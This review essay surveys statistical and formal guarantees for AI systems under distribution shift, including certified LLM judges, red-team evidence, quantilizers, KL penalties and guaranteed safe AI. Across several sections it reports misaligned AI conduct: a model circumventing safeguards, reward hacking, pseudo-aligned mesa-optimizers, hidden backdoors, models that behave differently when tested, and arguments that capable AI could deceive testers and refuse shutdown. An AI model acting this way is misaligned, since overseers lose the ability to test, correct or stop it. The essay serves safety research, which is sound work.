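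OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to retain instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replays show little about other kinds of failure, because the situations came from the same period of use that had prompted the safeguards.

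OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It did not publish the number of sessions, so outsiders can't use the 3/n rule to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

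## Guarantees stated for language models and agents

Several recent papers state guarantees for language models and for agents, which are systems that act through tools such as e-mail or a web browser. Most of these guarantees hold only if the cases met in use come from the same distribution as the test cases, or from a domain declared beforehand. Two of the papers try to correct for a change of distribution, but each succeeds only partly. Other work limits how far a system's actions can depart from those of a trusted policy.

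### Certificates for language-model judges

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to decide whether another model's answers are safe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) proves upper limits on how often such a judge is wrong. Lamb and Torr are at the University of Oxford, and Rudner is at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the company Vijil.

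They start from an existing judge, train a small set of adjustments called an adapter on labelled pairs of prompts and answers, and then compress the adapter. As in the PAC-Bayes bounds for image networks, the limit grows with K, the divergence of the trained model from the prior. Here K is the number of bits needed to write down the compressed adapter, plus a few more to record that number, times ln 2. If the judge is wrong on a share r of n labelled pairs, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most the largest R that satisfies:

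r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − R)) ≤ [K + ln((2 + √(2n))/0.05)]/n

Short descriptions therefore give low limits. For a judge with eight billion parameters, the smallest adapter has one two-bit number for each of 32 layers, or 64 bits in all. Storing a separate 16-bit scale for each layer brings the total to 576 bits, and sharing one scale across all layers reduces it to 80 bits. The table shows the limits for a judge that is wrong on 10% of the labelled pairs, at the sizes of the smallest and largest datasets in the paper.

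| Length of the adapter | Limit with 792 pairs | Limit with 300,567 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 576 bits | 59% | 11.7% |
| 80 bits | 27% | 10.7% |

A separate test set of 792 pairs would give a limit of about 12%, but the developers couldn't also train on those pairs. The PAC-Bayes method lets them use all their labels both to train and to calculate the limit.

Lamb and colleagues computed certificates for five judges on four datasets, covering both the error rate and the accuracy of the judge's stated probabilities. Adapters with a shared scale gave the lowest limit in all 40 cases, while LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, always gave a vacuous limit. On the largest dataset, LoRA adapters took 0.8 million to 28 million bits. Adapters with a shared scale had limits of 16.9% to 22.6% on that dataset, but their measured error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

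The certificate limits the judge's total error rate, which includes both missed harm and false alarms. A limit of 17% therefore guarantees that harmful answers the judge lets through make up at most 17% of all answers. But if only 1% of answers are harmful, a judge that lets every answer through has an error rate of 1% and meets that limit.

The labelled pairs must also come from the distribution the judge will be used on. That distribution depends on the prompts, the model that writes the answers, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its decoding settings, which control how it picks each word. It may include attacks, and the smallest dataset consists entirely of attempts to get around a model's safeguards. If any of these change, Lamb and colleagues require a new calculation on labelled pairs from the new distribution. For an existing adapter, those pairs are a fresh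 test set, so an ordinary confidence limit would be enough.

A judge can itself cause a change of distribution. Ray (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University, explains in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once a safeguard blocks some of an agent's actions and the agent proposes others, tests run without the safeguard may no longer describe the agent's behaviour.

### What a clean red-team test can show

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs calculates how much an evaluator's opinion should change when a test produces no harmful output.

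Suppose the evaluator is deciding between an elevated harm rate, p, and an acceptable rate of half that. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the odds in favour of the elevated rate are multiplied by:

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ ≈ exp(−np/2)

Halving the odds requires np/2 to be at least ln 2. Clean trials on 100,000 prompts can therefore halve the odds only if the elevated rate p is at least about 1.4 in 100,000.

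This is consistent with the 3/n rule, by which 100,000 trials without harm put the rate below 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. But the trials can't distinguish between two rates below that limit. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 passes all the trials 37% of the time, and one with half that rate passes them 61% of the time.

Kaur gives the number of clean trials needed for stronger conclusions:

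| Elevated harm rate | To halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The appropriate column depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, the evaluator needs the last column. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result on all of them is enough to divide the odds by 10 for a rate of 1%, but lowers them by only 23% for a rate of 0.1%. Prompts written from the same template provide less evidence. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the effective number of prompts is only 29% of the total.

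Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a red-team campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign instead succeeds 85% of the time against an acceptable model, a failure lowers those odds by only a third. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, evaluators need a reference model known to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results.

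All these numbers concern the harm rate on the test's own prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and the similar benchmark HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries, using a similarity score based on shared words. The average similarity was 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. A claim about the harm rate in use needs a further assumption, such as a cap on the density ratio. With a cap of 10, the 100,000 clean trials limit that rate to 3 in 10,000.

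### Certification within a declared operating domain

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems the way aviation authorities certify aircraft software. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and declares which variations in the input the system must tolerate. Testers then estimate the system's failure probability across those variations, without access to its internal workings.

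The estimate relies on an existing method called RoMA. Testers take an input that the system classifies correctly, change it at random within the declared limits, and record the highest confidence the system gives to any wrong answer for each changed version. If these values follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, that distribution gives the probability that the confidence in a wrong answer will exceed a chosen threshold. An extension, gRoMA, averages the result over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

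RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons. The normality assumption often fails for language models when the changes are random typing errors. In one such experiment the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true values, but Levy and Perl accept that the method can't provide a formal certificate in these cases.

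The case study is an automatic braking system for cars, with an acceptable rate of one failure in a billion operating hours. It describes the procedure but reports no measurements, and the target looks out of reach. With the standard limit on the error of an average, which gRoMA uses, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. Even a test with no failures would need 4.6 billion trials. The target is also a rate per hour, while RoMA estimates a probability per altered image. And because the method starts from images that the system classifies correctly, it leaves out errors on unaltered images.

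Levy and Perl state that the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the declared domain. They suggest a monitor that detects when conditions leave the domain and switches the system to a safe fallback, such as a controlled stop. The authority would also have to recertify the system after any major update or change of domain.

### Prediction sets for questions from another subject

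Weighted conformal prediction requires density ratios, which are very hard to estimate for text. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates them with a domain classifier trained on 384-dimensional embeddings of the prompts.

A new prompt with a very large weight would still need a set containing every answer, so Lin and colleagues replace its weight with the largest weight among the calibration cases. This makes the sets smaller but weakens the guarantee. For a nominal 90%, it becomes:

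probability that the set contains the right answer ≥ 90% − weighted average of D

For each calibration case, D is the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole list of scores before and after swapping that case's score with the new case's score. If every D is at most 0.05, the set contains the right answer at least 85% of the time.

A second version of the theorem replaces D with distances between embeddings. It assumes that each score depends only on its own prompt's embedding, and that two prompts at distance d have score distributions no more than Ld apart. The loss is then at most 2L times the weighted average distance between the calibration prompts and the new prompt. If L is 0.1 and the average distance is 0.5, the guarantee falls from 90% to 80%. Testers can't verify either version without labelled target cases, because the scores are those of the correct answers,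 so the theorem explains when the method works but doesn't certify that it will.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a six-option version of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. With 16 open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, they calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell well below 90% on some pairs for every model, and for several models it was below 90% on more than half the pairs. The new method used slightly larger prediction sets and raised median coverage for every model. It also made large shortfalls less common but did not eliminate them.

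The sets can still become uninformative. If the calibration cases have an effective sample size below nine, a nominal 90% set contains all six options. The method also requires a batch of unlabelled prompts from the target. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended answers would need new scores and new ways to evaluate the sets.

### Repairing a certificate after a shift

A system that may refuse can restore its accuracy by answering fewer cases, as in the theory of learning with abstention. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study systems that answer only when a confidence score is high enough. They certify, separately for each group of cases, that at least 90% of the answers given are right.

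Such certificates can require a lot of data even without a shift. Suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong and the developers want an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is within the 10% limit. For a single group, they need 179 labelled answers. For 50 groups whose certificates must all be valid together, they need 450 in each. If 9% of the answers are wrong, the number per group rises to 13,407, because 9% is hard to distinguish from 10%.

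Priye and colleagues then created shifts in CLINC150, a dataset of short requests that a classifier assigns to categories such as booking a flight. Requests that fit no category, which the classifier should recognize as such, made up 6.25% of the original data. When the team raised this share to 30%, only 75.3% of the answers given under the old thresholds were correct. Reweighting the calibration data with the exact ratios raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated ratios, it answered 68.7%, but its accuracy was 86.7%, below the target.

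In another test, the team kept the requests the same but turned some confident right answers into wrong ones, so all the density ratios remain 1 and reweighting changes nothing. After a change of 5%, new labels brought accuracy back to 91.3%, with the system answering 51.7% of requests. After a change of 10%, no threshold passed, so the system refused every request. Monitoring was also slow, as a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a change of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

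### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes that designers limit how much a system's actions can differ from those of a trusted policy, rather than predict how its inputs will change. The trusted policy could be, for example, the recorded decisions of human staff.

A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by their estimated usefulness. It keeps the top fraction q of the trusted policy's probability and chooses among those actions at random, in their original proportions. Write b(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted policy and s(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Each action that remains has its probability divided by q, and the others have probability 0, so s(a) is never more than b(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative:

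expected cost = Σ s(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(a) × c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted policy. This is the capped-ratio bound with B = 1/q, applied to actions instead of inputs. If q is 0.01 and the trusted policy causes serious harm in one decision in a million, the quantilizer causes it in at most one in 10,000. The quantilizer's rate reaches this limit if every harmful action is in the top 1%. If the trusted policy causes serious harm in 1% of decisions, the limit is 100%.

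The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, because the inequality holds for every cost function. Taylor also proved that no policy that gives the same protection against every possible cost function has higher expected usefulness. A similar method draws 100 actions from the trusted policy and takes the one with the highest score. No action can then be more than 100 times as likely as under the trusted policy, so the same bound applies.

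Long tasks are a problem because the caps on each step multiply. If a system chooses each of ten steps with q = 0.01, a sequence of steps can become up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as under the trusted policy. Keeping the overall cap at 100 over 50 steps requires a q of about 0.91 at each step, which leaves little room to improve on the trusted policy. Designers could treat a whole plan as one action, but the system would then have to generate and compare complete plans before acting.

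### KL and chi-squared limits on a trained policy

Developers usually train language models to score well on a proxy reward, such as a learned prediction of human ratings. They often add a penalty for KL divergence from a reference model, to keep the trained model from exploiting errors in the proxy. The penalty limits the average log ratio between the two models' action probabilities, but it doesn't cap the ratio for any single action.

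Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), of the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *Correlated Proxies* for a chi-squared limit instead. Scale the true reward and the proxy so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let k be their correlation, which must be positive. The proxy then equals k times the true reward plus √(1 − k²) times an error that also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz argument used for chi-squared sets, a policy at chi-squared divergence C from the reference can raise the average error by at most √C. Therefore:

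gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − k²) × C)]/k

If k is 0.8 and C is 1, the square root is 0.6. A policy that gains 0.9 standard deviations on the proxy must gain at least 0.375 in true reward. If it gains only 0.5 on the proxy, the true reward may have fallen by up to 0.125.

No similar bound holds for KL divergence when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose that under the reference model the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. Errors above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to 0.1% has a KL divergence of only 0.034 nats from the reference, but its average error is about 1,500 higher. A chi-squared limit of the same size would keep the increase below 0.16. The formula for the worst case over a KL set also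 gives no finite bound here, because it contains the average of exp(tℓ), which is infinite for errors like these.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty increases the true reward. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, so the heavy-tailed result is a warning more about future sources of reward than about those models.

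Laidlaw and colleagues also measure divergence between joint distributions of situations and actions. This matters for agents, because a small change in behaviour can lead to situations that the reference policy rarely reaches. They report that their chi-squared penalty reduced the exploitation of proxy errors more than the usual KL penalty did in four settings, including the training of a language model.

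### The same policy in new situations

A limit on a policy compares it with another policy in the same circumstances. A quantilizer's limit therefore depends on the harm the trusted policy would cause in the situations that now arise, which may differ from its past record. Suppose human staff approved payments with one serious error in a million, but a new type of fraud would have raised their error rate to one in 1,000. With q = 0.01, the limit on the quantilizer's error rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten, although its actions are no further from those of the staff than before.

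Using the past record requires a separate limit on how much the situations change. If no situation becomes more than B times as likely, and the trusted policy acts as before in each one, the two caps multiply:

harm rate in use ≤ (1/q) × B × trusted policy's past harm rate

With q = 0.01, B = 10 and a past rate of one in a million, the limit is one in 1,000. The trusted policy's record provides no limit on harm in situations that never arose in the past, even if the new system copies the policy exactly.

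Another weakness of a training penalty is that developers measure the divergence only on the prompts used in training, so the trained model and the reference model may answer other prompts very differently. A quantilizer avoids this problem by applying its cap every time it acts, provided it can still sample from the trusted policy in the new situation. It can't sample from recorded human decisions if no one has faced the same choice. The designers would then need a model that predicts what people would have done, and the guarantee would depend on that prediction.

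## Whether a bound can be stated for open-ended use

A bound on the failure rate seems to need four things, and open-ended use seems to provide none of them:

1. A target distribution, or a set of distributions that contains it.
2. A limit on the size of the shift, such as a radius or a cap on the density ratio, that someone can justify from outside the test data.
3. A loss that is defined on cases nobody has seen yet.
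4. A model whose behaviour doesn't depend on whether someone is testing it.

If all four premises were strictly necessary and none could be met, no bound would be possible. Each of them has exceptions, though.

### Testing the premises

A bound doesn't need a specified target distribution if the property holds for every input. Suppose ordinary software between an assistant and a bank rejects all payments above $100. If the code is correct, the rate of larger payments through that channel is zero under every target distribution Q. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) places specifications that hold in all possible worlds at the top of its scale of assurance. Such properties tend to be narrow, and this one would still allow 50 payments of $99 to a fraudster. PQ-learning, in which the model may refuse to answer, is another exception. It allows any target distribution,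 but the learner needs unlabelled inputs from that distribution.

The limit on the shift has to come from outside the test data because, as in the two-worlds argument, those data can be identical whether the shift is harmless or disastrous. One outside source is the record of earlier shifts. Suppose developers could accurately measure how much an assistant's traffic changed in each of the last 36 months. If every ordering of those changes and the next one is equally likely, the chance that the next change exceeds all 36 is at most 1/37, or about 2.7%. The largest past change would then be a defensible radius. However, a new capability or tool makes it doubtful that every ordering is equally likely. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and argue that engineers should assume a shift will occur.

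Defining a loss on new cases is easy for some tasks and hard for others. For a robot, the loss might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. A bound is still possible with a vague loss, but it is less precise. If two reasonable definitions of harm disagree on 2% of cases in use, a limit of 1% under one definition implies only a limit of 3% under the other, and nobody knows the rate of disagreement before the new cases arrive.

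The fourth premise is partly a special case of the first two. If a model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, its inputs must differ between testing and use, and that difference is part of the shift from P to Q. But testers may be unable to find the cue the model relies on. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that models can be given hidden behaviours that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

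*Generalization and caution agenda* argues that many failures in use can be seen as results of distribution shift, because developers would presumably not release a model that behaved badly in training. This is a useful simplification, but developers may also release a model whose known failures they consider acceptable, or miss failures because they were rare in training.

### A failure that the tests never trigger

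Suppose a model fails whenever some event E occurs, and never fails otherwise. E never occurs under P, but it occurs in an unknown share e of cases under Q, the distribution in use. For example, E could occur when a case involves a tax rule that lawmakers passed after the tests, or when the model has a real opportunity to act without oversight. The failure rate is then 0 under P and e under Q.

| Kind of bound | Limit on the failure rate | What testers need to know |
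|---|---|---|
| Total variation | The distance, which is at least e | An upper limit on the distance |
| HΔH-divergence | Half the divergence plus λ, which together are at least e | Inputs from use and a limit on λ |
| Importance weighting | The share of use that the tests can't represent, which is at least e | An upper limit on that share |
| KL or chi-squared set | 0, whatever the radius | That E never occurs in use |
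| Hellinger set | At least e, if the set contains Q | A radius large enough to contain Q |
| Wasserstein set | At least e, if the set contains Q | The same, and how far ordinary cases are from E |

The limit of 0 is correct for every distribution in the KL or chi-squared set, but Q is in neither set. Testers with a finite sample also can't be sure that E is impossible under P. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 tests without a failure put R(P) below 0.03%. A KL radius of 0.1 then gives a limit of about 2.8%, and a chi-squared radius of 0.1 gives about 0.6%. If e is 5%, both limits are wrong because the real shift is larger than either radius.

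Any valid limit must be at least e, so more tests from P can't replace information about how often E occurs. If testers grade m random cases from actual use and find no failures, they can conclude that e was below about 3/m during that period. Engineers may also be able to prevent E, for example by removing a tool. A model that is allowed to refuse sometimes doesn't need a limit on e. If its class contains rules that fit all the test data but disagree about what to do when E holds, it can refuse those cases however common they are.

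### Objectives that match only in training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how training could produce a model with such a hidden failure. The paper calls a model a mesa-optimizer if it searches internally for outputs that score well on some objective. Developers choose the objective that training uses to select a model, but they don't directly choose the objective that the model pursues. The paper calls a model pseudo-aligned if the two objectives agree on the training data but not in all other circumstances.

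In their example, developers train an agent to reach doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get the same score in training. If the developers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects, the second agent will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. Event E here is any maze in which the door isn't red, so a million more tests with red doors wouldn't reveal the difference. The agent's skill makes the failure worse because it lets the agent pursue the wrong objective effectively.

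Hubinger and colleagues don't claim that all models work like this, and they say the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers are poorly understood. They compare training with evolution, which favoured reproduction but produced people who sometimes choose not to have children, though they warn that the analogy wouldn't hold up under close scrutiny.

Two writers associated with agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, draw stronger conclusions. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers can't train an AI system capable of killing everyone by letting it cause a disaster and then correcting it. They have to train it where failures are survivable, and its good behaviour has to carry over to conditions where they are not. He adds that a system that understands its situation can choose outputs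 that deceive its testers, so behaviour alone can't settle whether it is safe.

Nate Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that abilities will carry over to new circumstances better than good objectives will. Many tasks reward accurate reasoning, so training on them develops the same general skills. Yudkowsky similarly points out that training corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but never corrects an objective that is wrong only outside the training data. Soares imagines a company that trains a system to let operators remove it from video games. When the system becomes much more capable, it still reasons well but no longer accepts shutdown, because staying in operation helps with almost any objective.

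Both writers rely heavily on human evolution, which is a single case and differs from training in many ways. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of this debate, also presents the opposite view, that good objectives carry over further than abilities do. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much supervision a system will have. The event-E example supports the narrower claim that success in tests doesn't imply success in new circumstances, but it doesn't show that failure in new circumstances is likely.

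*A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares testing an AI with making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would abuse power over a country. In the town, the residents can still stop him. Developers could make the test more realistic by giving an AI a fake opportunity to take control, but this works only if the AI is fooled. To apply the result to a more capable AI with a real opportunity, they need a theory of how the two cases differ, and they can't fully test that theory beforehand.

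### Replacing the test distribution with a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that tests are not enough for the most dangerous systems. They propose guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model. The proof may show that the system never violates the specification within that model, or it may give an upper limit on the probability of a violation. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

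A proof of this kind can cover event E even if no one knows how common E is. If the world model includes E as a possible situation, the verifier can require safe behaviour whenever it occurs. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving the system safe for all of them. But if the modellers never thought of E and their sets don't include it, the proof doesn't apply when E occurs. The difficulty is therefore making sure that the model includes every situation that matters.

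Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, they calculate that a verified policy remains safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in 1,000 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. Keeping it at 99% over the same number of steps requires an error probability of about one in 100,000 per step. The formula assumes that, at each step, the probability of error is at most ε given that the model has been right so far. Without that condition, the lower bound is 1 − nε, which is almost the same when nε is small. Both bounds require someone to justify ε for situations that don't yet exist, which is the second premise again.

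Learning the world model from data doesn't remove this problem. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that recent methods can learn world models with a measurable error, but the error may be larger in new situations than in the familiar ones where it was measured. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that accurate prediction is not enough to establish safety, because mistakes in observation, memory, planning or control can also lead to unsafe decisions.

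Andrew Dickson doubts that the approach can give strong guarantees about the physical world in the near term. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars as an example. Engineers verified that the program was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

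Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person requires a simulation of the whole body, with about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A whole-body simulation would also need accurate starting data. A Google project took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. For misinformation, the modellers wouldn't know which people to include, because a user can send a chatbot's answer to anyone. Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar objection about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't consider this a substitute for work on the safety of AI systems themselves.

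One reply, in a comment on Dickson's essay, is that the proposals concern narrower questions. A proof that a DNA synthesizer can't produce certain listed pathogens doesn't require a model of the human body. Defenders also argue that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they never have to analyse arbitrary ones. Both replies work best for restricted equipment and don't help much with an assistant that may affect any person or computer, because its designers would have to specify what harms people and computers whose weaknesses they don't know.

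Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They point out that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit, but this doesn't show that an accurate enough model is feasible. They add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI would need to predict only what matters to its plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every harmful side effect, using a model that people can check.

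*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal but says they remain difficult to construct. It also suggests guarantees for only some parts of a system. The payment filter is one such part.

### Restricted use, monitoring and repeated tests

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. People who write safety cases usually restrict the conditions rather than try to cover every possible use. They also monitor whether the system stays within those conditions, and test again when something changes.

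Levy and Perl apply this approach to automatic braking. They list conditions such as glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, multiply each condition's frequency by the probability of failure under it, and require the sum of these products to stay below the acceptable failure rate. Conditions missing from the list would add one more term to the sum. If the system always fails under them, their combined frequency must be below the acceptable rate. For a language model, even the list is hard to write. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in the formatting of a request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

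A monitor can reduce the harm from unlisted conditions. If 5% of cases fall outside the permitted conditions and the monitor misses a tenth of them, the missed cases add at most 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate, provided the fallback is safe. Testers can measure the miss rate only on departures they know about, so it may be much higher on others.

Repeated testing divides a large shift into smaller ones. If the distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most 0.001 between tests, the failure rate in the next period is at most 0.1 percentage points above the current rate. This bound holds even if the distribution eventually moves very far from where it started. But developers still have to justify the 0.001 limit. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has completed a million miles without intervention. That record could become misleading if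 other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

Small steps help only if people can learn from the failures. Over a million requests, an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the failure rate could mean 1,000 more failures. If these are wrong answers about tax, the developers can correct the model and compensate the users. But if a single failure is irreversible, even 100 requests carry a risk of up to 10%. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* likewise argues that however smoothly AI capabilities grow, developers still have to generalize from failures they can observe to failures that nobody survives.

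### Guarantees that assume no fixed distribution

Online learning has guarantees for sequences of cases that needn't come from any distribution, even if an opponent chooses each case to make the learner do as badly as possible. The learner answers each case and finds out its loss before the next one. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best of N fixed rules, called experts, on the same cases.

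In the simplest version, the learner has 1,000 rules for yes-or-no questions, and one of them is always right. It answers by majority vote among the rules that haven't yet made a mistake. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half the remaining rules were wrong and drop out, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however long the sequence. If no rule is perfect, the learner can give more weight to the more successful ones. With losses between 0 and 1 and T cases, a standard theorem gives:

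expected regret ≤ √(T × ln(N)/2)

For 1,000 rules and a million cases, the regret is at most about 1,860, or 0.19 percentage points per case. The theorem holds however often E occurs, but it assumes that after each case the learner receives feedback on how well every rule would have done. If all the rules fail when E occurs, the learner can also fail every time E occurs and still have no regret.

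These guarantees allow early mistakes, and an early mistake may be irreversible. Suppose a system must press one of two buttons, and the first press decides whether it earns 1 or 0 on every later step. In one world the left button is the good one, and in the other the right button is. A learner that can't tell the worlds apart has at least a 50% chance of pressing the wrong button in at least one of them, so its expected regret there grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. The theorem for experts doesn't count this loss, because it compares the learner and the experts only on the cases that actually occurred, and after an irreversible mistake those cases may be bad for every expert.

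In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda avoid blind trials by letting the system ask a human demonstrator. The system keeps a set of plausible policies for the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose one plausible policy approves a request 90% of the time and declines it 10%, while another approves it 60% of the time and declines it 40%. The system then approves 60% of the time, declines 10% and asks 30%. If either policy is the true one, the system is no more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator would be to take it.

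"Fully General Online Imitation Learning" proves that if an event E would be sufficiently unlikely with a demonstrator in control, it stays unlikely when an imitator that can ask the demonstrator for help is in control. It also proves that these requests become rare. The environment never has to reset, so the result applies even if some mistakes are irreversible. When E first occurs, the policies the imitator considers plausible may disagree, in which case it will probably ask for help. The proof assumes that the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates and that the demonstrator is always available to act. It also uses an idealized learner that would be impractical to compute in full, and it protects against E only as well as the demonstrator does.

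Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, addresses a different assumption, that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian learner needs this assumption, but the real world is too complicated for any learner to describe completely. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of environments that share some known features and are otherwise unrestricted. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over the set. This resembles distributionally robust optimization, but the set contains environments that respond to the agent's actions, and it needn't be centred on test data. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Kosoy's work as one way to model behaviour that nobody can predict precisely.

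Suppose an agent's hypothesis describes how a payment system works but places no limits on what customers do. E may then be arbitrarily common. If the agent has an action that is safe whether or not E holds, such as declining to pay, the worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on e. If every action can lead to disaster when E holds, the guarantee is vacuous. The set must still contain the true environment, but it need not describe every detail.

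An agent that has to learn which hypothesis is right faces the problem of irreversible errors again. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proves regret bounds for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options whose outcomes are only partly predictable. Each round starts afresh, so a bad choice can't ruin later rounds. Her earlier work on delegative reinforcement learning (2019) allows irreversible errors, but the agent can hand decisions to an advisor who avoids them. That analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, situations and actions.

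### No bound exists, none can be verified, or none is useful

The claim that open-ended use can't have a guarantee could mean several things. If it means that no bound exists, it is false, because a failure rate can't exceed 100%, the total variation bound holds for every pair of distributions, and the payment filter has a limit of zero under every distribution. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that no bound exists. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky denies that the problem is impossible in principle, and thinks people could solve it with a century and unlimited attempts. Soares calls it "silly" to seek provable safety guarantees for artificial general intelligence, and would call such a system safe if its chance of killing more than a billion people were below 50%. But he doesn't say that guarantees are impossible, and he thinks people can solve the technical problems.

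The claim that nobody can verify a bound is true if a model must answer every input, testers see only its behaviour on P, and nothing limits how often new situations occur or what the model does in them. No valid certificate can then go below 100%, because E could make up all of use. Changing any of these conditions can make a bound below 100% possible. Engineers can block an action, learn about the model's internal structure, let it refuse or ask for help, or grade a sample of its actual use.

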